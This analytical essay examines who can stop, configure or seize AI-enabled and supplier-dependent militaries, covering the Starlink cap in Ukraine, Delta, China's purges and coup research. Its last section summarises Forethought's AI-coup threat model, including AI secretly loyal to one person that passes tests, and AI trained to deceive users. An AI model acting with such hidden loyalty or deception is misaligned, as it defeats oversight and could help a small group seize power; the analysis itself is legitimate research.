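On the night of October 13, Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above about 160 km/h (100 mph). SpaceX had imposed a speed limit, and nobody had warned Ukraine's forces, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*. Some units lost drones before they understood the problem. One battalion first blamed the weather, then warned others not to launch. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's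 *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

The speed cap hurt air defense most directly. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 450 km/h, so one covers 37 kilometers in five minutes, while an interceptor held to 160 km/h covers 13 kilometers.

The Czech article *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (Centrum.cz, 2026) reports that Axios found connections worked at 180 km/h in European Union countries but dropped at 161 km/h once a terminal crossed into Ukraine. This makes a technical fault an unlikely explanation.

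Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. But *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said the drones that hit refineries didn't use Starlink and flew at only 70–90 km/h. If he is right, the cap could not have stopped those strikes. At most, it could have made them harder for Ukraine by weakening something else.

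On October 24, Ukraine's defense ministry said that connections were stable again above 400 km/h. In November, President Volodymyr Zelensky reported a new limit of 161 km/h, this time over Russian-occupied territory as well as the front line. SpaceX told Axios, "This is false. There has been no change," The Kyiv Independent reported in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

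Ukrainian units have adapted by adding other communication links. Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили* reports that Serhii Sternenko, who raises money for drones, said that on one day none of the drones using Starlink reached a Russian drone base, while those using his foundation's alternative did. He has an interest in promoting that alternative. Media reports also say that parts from hiSky, an Israeli satellite service, were found on downed Ukrainian drones. HiSky covers all of European Russia but can't carry good live video, so a pilot can redirect a drone but may not see the target clearly.

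### Who ordered the cap?

Nobody has publicly established who ordered the October cap. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service, according to 444's Hungarian-language *Reuters* (2026). Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself. One of its sources said he had discussed it with President Trump beforehand, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*.

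In a post reproduced in Antena 3's *Elon Musk dă vina pe Administrația Trump pentru restricționarea Starlink în Ucraina* (2026), Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the military and "ultimately POTUS". Trump denied involvement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department had issued no directive.

The two news reports could both be accurate, since a White House official could have made a request that Musk then passed to his engineers as an instruction. The way the cap ended also suggests that both Trump and Musk had influence. Trump asked Musk by phone to relax the limits, and service improved soon afterward, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a second Journal report.

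Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the Starlink disruptions in Ukraine, but he declined, calling them a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Two Democratic senators then gave Musk until November 30 to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026). European governments pay part of Ukraine's Starlink bill, but they had no say in the disruptions and were not warned about them.

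Senior American officials have not always known who was ordering their own government's cutoffs. In early 2025, military cargo flights carrying arms to Ukraine stopped after a verbal order from Hegseth's office. Top officials at the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department couldn't tell Kyiv who had given the order, and the flights resumed a week later, according to European Pravda's *Reuters* (2025). That July, Hegseth authorized another pause in weapons shipments without informing the White House, five sources told Bertrand and Cohen (*Hegseth did not inform the White House before he authorized pause*).

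### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said publicly that Trump had asked for the pause.

The US pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine took effect almost at once, but unevenly. A Ukrainian officer working in Russia's Kursk region received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on March 3, according to the Daily Herald. Another officer said targeting data for HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had stopped arriving even before the Oval Office argument, according to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). The pause also affected warnings of incoming Russian strikes. On March 7, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a portal for commercial satellite imagery,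 including images from the American company Maxar. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, but more slowly and in smaller quantities.

Washington resumed sharing intelligence on March 11, after talks in Saudi Arabia. During the pause, Ukraine relied on its own sources, including bases the CIA had helped set up to intercept Russian communications. France said it was still sharing intelligence. The pause did limited damage to Ukraine's long-range strikes with American missiles because it had few of those missiles left to aim.

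The pause in intelligence sharing was too short to show how well Ukraine could replace what it lost. Some intelligence goes out of date much faster than the rest: a warning is useless if it arrives an hour late, while a list of fuel depots stays useful for months because depots don't move. After a six-month cutoff, Ukraine would still have known where the depots were but not which air-defense batteries had moved to protect them.

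### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that reportedly developed Lavender, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms don't allow mass surveillance of civilians.

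Microsoft could have switched off the accounts of Israel's Unit 8200 in minutes, but it took seven weeks to decide to do so after the first report of the unit's recordings of Palestinian phone calls. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. There is no public evidence that the withdrawal stopped any strike or affected Lavender, the AI system Israel has used to identify suspected militants as targets.

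The unit had little trouble because another company sold nearly the same service, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot had no comparable second supplier. Microsoft withdrew from one use but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. Like Anthropic's ban on certain uses of Claude, the decision limited what the company would take part in, but it gave Microsoft no say in what the unit did next.

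### European reviews and replacements

European governments had begun reviewing their dependence on American software before the Starshield cap, and they reached different conclusions about Palantir. Swiss army experts warned in an internal report that they couldn't rule out American access to sensitive data if the army used the company's software, the magazine Republik reported in December 2025. They recommended considering alternatives. In Germany, the debate has mostly been about the police. Several German states use Palantir, and in 2025 the federal interior ministry considered it for national police forces.

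In September 2025, Britain's defence ministry announced a partnership under which Palantir planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. NATO had bought its own version of Palantir's Maven system that spring.

The Swiss were concerned about who could read the data, which is a separate question from who could cut off the service. Installing Palantir's software on Switzerland's own servers, with no outside connection, would have kept foreign readers out, but the army would still have needed the company for repairs and new versions.

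In January 2026, the European Parliament urged member states to rely less on non-EU suppliers for technology from semiconductors to cloud hosting. A satellite disruption later that year made the issue more urgent. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that militaries were hurrying to find alternatives by December.

| Network | Satellites | When it could help |
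|---|---|---|
| Starlink (US) | More than 11,000 | Now |
| OneWeb (France's Eutelsat) | About 650 | Now, but with larger terminals |
| Lightspeed (Canada) | 225 planned | Global service around early 2028 |
| SATCOMBw 4 (Germany) | 50 at first, hundreds later | 2029 |
| IRIS² (EU) | 348 planned | First launches in 2029 |
| OBRIA (Ukraine) | At least 100 needed | One test satellite in orbit |

The German figures come from an Arabic article, El Badil's *مخاوف أوروبية من الاعتماد على Starlink تدفع إلى بدائل بطيئة في البناء*. Most of the others come from IRTAFAX's *Союзники США шукають альтернативи Starlink після обмежень для України*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. OneWeb is the only alternative in the table that already works at scale. According to El Badil, OneWeb's terminals cost about 45 times as much as Starlink's. They are also bulky, which has made them hard to fit on drones.

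Europe probably can't replace Starlink on the battlefield before the end of the decade. Ukraine wants to stop depending on SpaceX, but its first step, the OBRIA test satellite, reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket.

### Denying a force without directing it

No supplier aimed a weapon in any of these cases. SpaceX could cut a drone's connection to its pilot, but it couldn't redirect the drone. Microsoft could close an account, but it couldn't choose which calls the analysts listened to.

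A supplier can still influence how a force fights by selectively withholding what it provides. The speed cap impaired interceptors but did not affect slow drones. A geographic limit can put an area out of a force's reach, which is why Zelensky objected that restrictions over occupied territory treated it as not Ukrainian.

Intelligence gives a supplier more influence than a satellite link does, because it can shape which targets the recipient strikes. Suppose an ally sends the coordinates of 50 ammunition depots a week but no refineries. The recipient still approves every strike, but it chooses from the ally's list, much as a commander using target-ranking software chooses from the software's list. Unless it has its own satellites to find other targets, it will mostly hit depots.

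A supplier could in principle also tamper with updates and mission data. A state that writes another country's mission data could leave out a radar or mislabel it, and the pilot might not discover the error in time to avoid the radar. There is no public evidence that the United States has ever done this to an F-35 customer, and discovery would severely damage American arms sales.

Suppliers can also threaten to withhold support to get what they want. Zelensky said the Trump administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine halted its refinery strikes. Ukraine had kept striking refineries despite repeated American demands, so even heavy dependence on a supplier didn't guarantee obedience. A government fighting for its survival may accept a large loss of capability rather than give up an attack it considers essential.

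### A faction in a dependent military

Suppose officers seize the defense ministry of a country that flies American jets and runs its drones over a foreign satellite network, and the supplier state objects and cuts off support. If the struggle for the capital lasts four days, a ban on spare parts would make no difference. Only cutting satellite links, intelligence feeds or cloud hosting could work fast enough to matter, and even that would do little against soldiers who hold a television station with rifles and trucks.

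The supplier would first have to decide which side is its customer. If it can disable terminals one by one, and someone tells it which units hold them, it could keep loyal brigades connected and cut off the rest. A supplier that preferred the faction could instead isolate the elected government's last loyal units without sending troops.

A supplier state might not decide in time. The October cap lasted about ten days, and American officials publicly disagreed throughout about who was responsible. A faction could try to prolong that kind of confusion by keeping the accounts in the ministry's name and paying the bills as usual. One well-placed ally in a supplier state could also be enough to tip a short struggle, since Hegseth's office stopped arms flights with a verbal order.

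If the faction survived its first weeks, the slow cutoffs would start to matter. Its jets would become less reliable each month, and the supplier could offer parts in exchange for elections or the release of prisoners. But the country's air defenses would also weaken, and its neighbors would notice. The supplier would find it hard to punish the faction without exposing civilians to attack, because both depend on the same links.

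A country that ran its own satellites and wrote its own mission data would no longer have to fear being cut off by Washington or SpaceX. But it would also lose an outside check on its own forces, because a faction that captured the defense ministry might gain the power to shut those systems down.

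## How do Ukraine and China divide control of AI-enabled forces?

In Ukraine, hundreds of units choose and fly their own drones, and the defense ministry runs the software they share. In China, one Communist Party commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands both the troops and the networks. Ukrainian officials and soldiers discuss their arrangement openly, but outsiders know China's mainly from official newspapers, procurement notices and announcements of dismissals, so conclusions about China are much less certain.

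### Delta, from volunteers to the ministry

Delta is a live battlefield map that Ukrainian soldiers open on phones, tablets and laptops. It also has tools for streaming drone video, planning flights and sending messages. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, a Vietnamese article that retells a press report, describes how an assault regiment used Delta against one running Russian soldier. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map, visible to every nearby unit. The first attack drone missed, so the officer sent the location and video to drone crews in two other units. The article mentions no approval from a higher headquarters, although one could have been watching the same map.

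Delta's ownership has moved steadily toward the state. Some of its founding volunteers joined the armed forces in 2016 and built the first version in a military unit. In 2021, the defense ministry launched an innovation center as that unit's successor, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that the center took over Delta in 2023. For years, most of the army had resisted Delta and kept using paper maps and radios. In August 2025, then defense minister Denys Shmyhal signed a decree to introduce it at every level and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange" (Rozouvan, in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*).

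The center's engineers therefore hold the power to modify Delta, and they updated it more than 30 times in the first year of the full-scale war. They also hold much of the power to configure it, because each level of command has different permissions. A separate tool lets administrators wipe military data from a lost phone, though when CSIS wrote, soldiers could choose whether to install it.

Units keep some of these powers. A unit that streams drone video through Delta decides who may watch. The military analyst Rob Lee says in Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* that junior commanders can also use the system, with some limits, while the US Army restricts such information to a smaller group for fear of leaks. Units have also written parts of the software. A territorial defense battalion built Vezha, which analyzes live drone video, and the ministry's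 center later improved it and connected it to Delta.

The center's own AI, Avengers, searches video for enemy equipment. In September 2024, the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces a week, or roughly 52,000 a month. By then, soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month to the map, so people probably still found most of the targets. Avengers may find a larger share now, which would give whoever trains it more influence over what crews attack.

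Foreign companies and states control the rest. Delta's data sits on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles but lets the host cut off access. Many front-line users reach Delta through Starlink. Palantir keeps a small team in Kyiv that adapts its own software to the front, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Ukraine also lets partners train AI models on its combat data, but it is unclear who may retrain those models afterward.

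Ukraine is becoming a supplier as well. On November 24, 2026, it signed a letter of intent that would let Germany adapt Delta and help develop it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global* reports that Germany would get no access to Ukraine's combat data.

### Units that shop for their own weapons

In 2024, Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, said they attacked more than 240 targets deep in Russia and in occupied territory in the first 48 days of 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *From Ryazan to Tuapse*, 2026). The branch claimed 1,224 targets of all kinds on one day in February (Khomenko, *Ukrainian Drone Forces Wipe Out 44 Russian Drone Launch Sites*, 2026).

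But the branch doesn't control most of the country's drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* that Ukrainian forces as a whole hit more than 800,000 targets with drones by mid-June. That is about 4,800 a day, or four times the branch's total for that day in February. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that crews in ordinary brigades launch most of the strikes. Many brigades also run workshops where soldiers change a drone's radio, battery or warhead, so the people who can modify the weapon may be a few miles from the front.

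These units buy many of their drones with points. A unit submits video of a strike, the ministry's team verifies it, and the unit receives "ePoints" to spend in the online store Brave1 Market. More than 400 units have joined the updated program. In under a year, they ordered over 500,000 drones and other equipment worth more than 33 billion hryvnias, or about $750 million, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026) notes that these deliveries are in addition to what the state buys centrally.

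A battalion that needs drones resistant to a new kind of jamming can therefore order them without persuading a general. But the store sells only equipment that officials have approved in advance, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*.

The ministry also sets the number of points each kind of strike earns, which lets it influence targeting without giving orders. Suppose a crew has enough drones to hit either six trucks near the front or two trucks far behind it. At ten points per truck, the near trucks are worth 60 points and the distant ones 20. If the ministry quadruples the points for distant hits, the distant trucks are worth 80. The crew's commander can still choose the near trucks, perhaps because they carry ammunition to Russian infantry, but the unit earns 20 fewer points to exchange for drones.

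The ministry already plans to adjust points for range, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

The points system may also favor results that a camera can record, such as a truck burned by a drone. A jammer that makes an enemy drone miss may leave no such proof. The head of Kvertus, a Ukrainian jammer maker, told Army Technology that he saw no systematic bias against jamming units, though he suggested standardizing how they confirm their results. His customers can spend points on his products, which gave him a reason to be tactful.

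### The ministry and the General Staff

In January 2026, Ukraine's new defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered every drone crew to use Mission Control, a part of Delta where crews enter their drone type, launch point, route and task. He promised monthly ratings and full information on crews and commanders (UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched*). By March, every army corps was using Mission Control, and battalions, the General Staff and the ministry received the same data at the same time (UNN's *In two months, the Defense Forces deployed a unified drone control system*).

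The ministry could now see each day how well the General Staff's troops were fighting. It also controlled the software and much of the equipment, but the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, controlled the troops.

Fedorov fell out with Syrskyi and urged President Volodymyr Zelensky to replace him. Zelensky refused, and Fedorov lost his own job on July 15. Fedorov says that his initiatives were blocked (Kyiv Independent, *Zelensky rejected push to fire Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, Fedorov reveals*, 2026). Unnamed sources described a dispute over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities (Osmanqizi, *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister*, 2026). Zelensky acknowledged that the disagreements between the ministry and the General Staff went beyond personalities (Teslova, *Zelenskyy appoints head of Ukraine's intelligence service as acting defense minister*, 2026).

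According to Bereziuk's *Yevheniy Khmara officially became Minister of Defense*, protesters who supported Fedorov also demanded Syrskyi's removal, and Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi a week later. Fedorov, the minister, had the data and Syrskyi, the general, had the troops, but neither could remove the other, and the president replaced both. If Fedorov's account is right, though, the split also delayed reforms during a war.

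### China's party commission and its networks

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party rather than the government. Their highest body is the Central Military Commission, which has a party version and a state version. Xi chairs both, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

The party also has its own officers inside the military. Each service has a commander, who runs operations, and a political commissar, who is a uniformed party official in charge of discipline and ideology (Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*). Lower-level units pair officers in much the same way. A commander who wanted to misuse a force would have to deceive or recruit the commissar, who could warn the party. It is unclear whether commissars have any say over an AI system's training data or thresholds.

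In April 2024, Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and other information units, and split it into three forces, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025). One of the three is the Information Support Force. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, thinks it grew out of the base that ran and defended the PLA's communications networks. China's defense ministry said the Central Military Commission would command the new force directly.

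The officers who run the networks thus report to Xi's commission, not to the regional commanders who would fight a war. If AI systems depend on those networks, the Information Support Force could probably stop the systems or limit who uses them, and Xi could order this without going through a regional commander. This is an inference from the organization chart, since no public evidence shows what the force's administrators can do to a particular targeting system.

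The reasons for the reorganization are uncertain. Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force* suggests corruption, bureaucratic infighting, a wish for better performance, or all three. Analysts also disagree about the rank of the new space and cyber forces.

### What the PLA's newspaper says about AI and command

The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, consistently says that AI should assist commanders and never replace them. A December 31, 2024 article called AI a "tool guided by human judgment" (The Star, *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). The newspaper also urged the PLA to adopt AI faster after the war with Iran (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

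The political scientist Jaehwan Lim conducted the largest study of this writing, a keyword search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found that the number of articles saying a human commander keeps the final decision or responsibility when forces use AI rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose 2.6-fold, so the message became only somewhat more common relative to coverage of AI.

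Most of these articles defend the commander's role on practical grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments outnumbered arguments about party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because officers may also defend the commander's role to protect their standing against political interference. The newspaper prints only what the institution authorizes, so it can't show what officers believe or how they use the software.

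Other evidence points to greater ambitions for AI. Lim cites three American researchers who studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests and concluded that China's leaders might use decision-support software to make up for officers they consider weak and inexperienced. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* likewise suggests that continued corruption could push leaders toward AI-enabled command. But it describes an eventual "command brain" as distant, partly because the PLA lacks trustworthy data and skilled people. Procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but the software may work badly or never reach a headquarters.

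### What the purges suggest about trust

Xi has removed many of the people through whom the party controls the army. The Rio Times cites a count of more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. In January 2026, investigators targeted Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran operational planning. Only two of the commission's seven seats are now filled, by Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

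The purges also reached the officers whose job was to monitor other officers. The nine expelled in October 2025 included the political commissars of the army and the navy and the top two officials of the department that oversees political work, according to Business Standard's *China's Communist Party reshuffles elite ranks amid sweeping military purge* (2025). In August 2026, Zhong Shaojun, a close aide whom Xi had once assigned to monitor corruption at the commission, lost his seat in the legislature. Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) quotes a former CIA analyst who saw a pattern of Xi purging apparently loyal subordinates. Another scholar thought the bribes available in military procurement had been too tempting for Zhong.

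Lim argued in August that Xi could fill the empty seats at a single party meeting and seemed willing to leave them vacant. When the party's Central Committee met in late October, it confirmed 33 expulsions but left the five seats empty, which fits Lim's argument. Xi may also just be waiting for the commission's term to end in the fall of 2027. NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reports that a new commission should follow then.

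The purges could also make the AI worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news. If every brigade says that 90 percent of its trucks work when only 60 percent do, a planning tool will count on 50 percent more working trucks than the army has. Systems that rely on cameras and radar would suffer much less. The commission's rules from late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results," so the problem is real enough for the leadership to forbid it. But Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that linked pressure on officers to bad data for AI. He can't tell whether Chinese officers have missed the connection or can't publish it.

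### Many owners or one

| Power | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Unit commanders, under the General Staff | Regional commanders, under the commission and Xi |
| Stop | Commanders, ministry administrators, foreign hosts, Starlink | The commission, and probably commissars and the Information Support Force |
| Configure | The ministry sets access and points; units choose drones and share video | Probably the commission's departments and the Information Support Force |
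| Modify | Ministry engineers for Delta; units and firms for drones | Unclear, probably military institutes and contractors |

A group that took over Ukraine's innovation center could blank the map or put false targets on it, but it wouldn't command the brigades. They would still have their drones and radios, and many use another targeting app, Kropyva, that is not fully integrated with Delta. This independence also makes the force hard to supervise. If inspecting one unit's drone software took one person two days, ten ministry inspectors would need 16 weeks to inspect 400 units. A unit that changed its software every month would have changed it three or four times by then.

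Xi needs to supervise far fewer organizations, since he can send inspectors to the one force that runs the networks and dismiss its commander the same day. But anyone who could issue orders in his name would control the whole structure, and with five commission seats empty, fewer senior officers could question such an order.

Central ownership doesn't guarantee accurate information, either. A Chinese officer may be able to exaggerate just by filling in a form, whereas a Ukrainian crew would have to fake the video that units must submit to earn points. These videos let Ukraine check many of its units' claims, and the Office of the President of Ukraine says the military recorded each of the nearly 820,000 drone strikes of 2025.

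Ukraine has also been moving toward a single owner. Shmyhal's decree made Delta the common channel for data, and Fedorov's order added every drone crew's flights. Artillery was due to follow. Each step lets the ministry supervise more of the force but also makes Delta more useful to anyone who captures it.

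## How small a faction could seize control?

A few well-placed people could stop a modern armed force from functioning, but seizing one still takes leaders whom thousands of others will obey. A faction is the group of people who must actively cooperate for a seizure of control to succeed. It has usually been much smaller than the force it captured, because the rest of the force only had to stay out of the way. AI could shrink the faction further by removing the need for people who might refuse. But the argument that one person could seize control alone relies on AI that can replace soldiers, which doesn't exist yet.

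### Why coups have needed many people

In a coup, one part of the military usually moves against another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters tend to claim control before they have it, hoping that saying so will make it true.

Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the better-armed side wins, or an election among officers, who back the cause they prefer. Singh interviewed officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most told him that their politics had little to do with their choice.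 They backed the side they expected to win, partly to protect their soldiers.

Suppose a colonel with 600 soldiers near the capital hears at dawn that some generals have seized the government. He counts ending up on the losing side as a loss of 10 points and, because he dislikes the plotters, joining them as a loss of 3. If he gives them a 60 percent chance of winning, he expects to lose 7 points by joining (4 for the risk of defeat, plus 3) and 6 by resisting, so he resists. At 70 percent, he expects to lose 6 by joining and 7 by resisting, so he joins. Every other colonel is making a similar calculation, and each one's estimate depends on what he expects the others to do. Plotters who can raise everyone's estimate from 60 to 70 percent win over all of them without changing anyone's politics.

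Coup plotters so often try to seize the radio station because everyone in the military hears a broadcast at the same time, and each officer therefore knows that the others have heard it. Even a viral tweet reaches only about 2 percent of the population over several days, Singh said in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*.

A coup can fail because its leaders fear that their troops will refuse orders, even before any do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the senior officers supported the Soviet coup of August 1991, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the idea that soldiers were deserting the plot in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

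### Success by rank

If coups depend on what officers expect, senior plotters should succeed more often, because other officers find their claims easier to believe. Two datasets fit this prediction. One is Singh's, which covers 471 coup attempts. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports Singh's success rates. The other is from *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), which counts 477 attempts.

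| Who led the attempt | Share that succeeded | Dataset and years |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | Almost 70% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Just over 40% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Captains and below, including enlisted soldiers | Under 30% | Singh, 1950–2000 |
| Officers who already belonged to the political elite | 76.4% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |
| All other officers | 29% | Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 |

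Albrecht and colleagues sorted plotters by closeness to political power instead of by rank alone. They counted Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser as an outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, even though a general took part. They counted him as an insider when he pushed that general aside in 1954, because by then he sat on the ruling junta. The gap they found between insiders and outsiders is even wider than the one Singh found between generals and junior soldiers, which suggests that position matters at least as much as rank.

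The figures don't prove Singh's explanation. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that generals also command more troops and weapons, so they might win by force. Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026) therefore argues in *When Coups Win* that success rates show how much risk plotters will accept, and little about the governments they attack. A captain who expects to be executed whether or not he acts may attempt a coup at worse odds than a general who could retire comfortably.

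In Capozza's model, influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the center of power, and extra people add nothing. If that is right, size is a poor measure of a faction's strength, and one general whose orders a division will follow matters more than 500 soldiers without a leader.

### When the rest of the army stays still

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, describes how a small group can overthrow a government. Quinlivan (1999) wrote in *Coup-Proofing* that the book had influenced nearly everyone's thinking about coups. According to Time's *How to Seize a Country*, the book's central point is that plotters must identify the forces that could stop them and neutralize those forces beforehand. Luttwak writes that the average coup takes about 13 hours once it is under way. Speed helps because officers who are waiting to see who wins have little time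 to organize against the plot.

A small force can therefore win if the large one does nothing, but it can also lose badly. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers were leaning toward joining them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and it collapsed within days. Orbach cites the revolt as evidence against Singh's view that officers' beliefs hardly matter, because almost nobody in the army would defy an emperor they considered divine. In the colonel's calculation, joining would have subtracted so many points that no chance of winning could make up for it.

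Large armies are also harder for middle-ranking officers to seize. Turkey had about 410,000 active personnel spread across the country in 2016, and Hale argues that plotters can hardly take such a force without its top commanders. In that year's failed coup, plotters occupied a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In 1960, however, a group of middle-ranking Turkish officers had succeeded. They recruited four generals late in the plot and arrested the chief of the General Staff.

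A faction needs some people to act and many others to stand aside. AI could replace the people who act and change what the others believe is happening.

### The argument that one person could be enough

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could let a handful of people, or one person, seize control. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of very advanced AI.

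The argument starts from the fact that people can refuse to cooperate. Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. In established democracies, soldiers usually remain loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so coup attempts are rare.

Machines could remove that check by doing the soldiers' work. Forethought describes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it acknowledged broad disagreement about when, or whether, such AI will arrive, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

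Replacing soldiers helps a plotter only if the machines obey him. That obedience could be built in openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under threat rushes to buy AI-controlled robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the robots were designed.

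The loyalty could also be secret, with the AI behaving normally in tests and in service until the person it served called on it. Forethought thinks the heads of leading AI companies pose the greatest risk here. They could have their own AI systems do the technical work on the next generation, with few employees able to notice. If a military later used that generation to design or run its weapons, the loyalty could carry over.

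A few people could also have sole access to the strongest AI. Companies and governments will probably keep the most dangerous systems from the public, and once AI does most AI research, fewer employees will need access to them. A small group might then have far better planning and hacking tools than anyone trying to stop it. Forethought suggests that such a group could seize other people's automated weapons or secretly build its own.

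The argument's last step is that a plotter doesn't need a fully automated military. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

| Premise | Does it need AI beyond today's? |
|---|---|
| Plotters now depend on many people who can refuse | No |
| Machines can replace those people | Yes, and the military would have to use the machines widely |
| The machines openly obey one person | The obedience doesn't, but the replacement does |
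| The machines are secretly loyal to one person | Yes, if the loyalty has to survive serious testing |
| A few people alone have the strongest AI | Yes, if that AI has to beat every expert |
| Part of the force is enough | No, but only if the rest stays still |

Forethought says all three of its risk factors (open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access) depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Military AI already follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to its operators, but it cannot yet do the whole job of a person who might refuse an order. On secret loyalty, researchers can already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought considers that deception basic and easy to discover.

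Since Forethought published its report, exclusive access has come closest to reality. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, largely because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave it only to selected organizations. But a group of companies and agencies is far larger than the handful of people the argument requires, and rival developers were likely to catch up before long. Forethought noted in 2025 that military systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for hacking alone to enable a coup.

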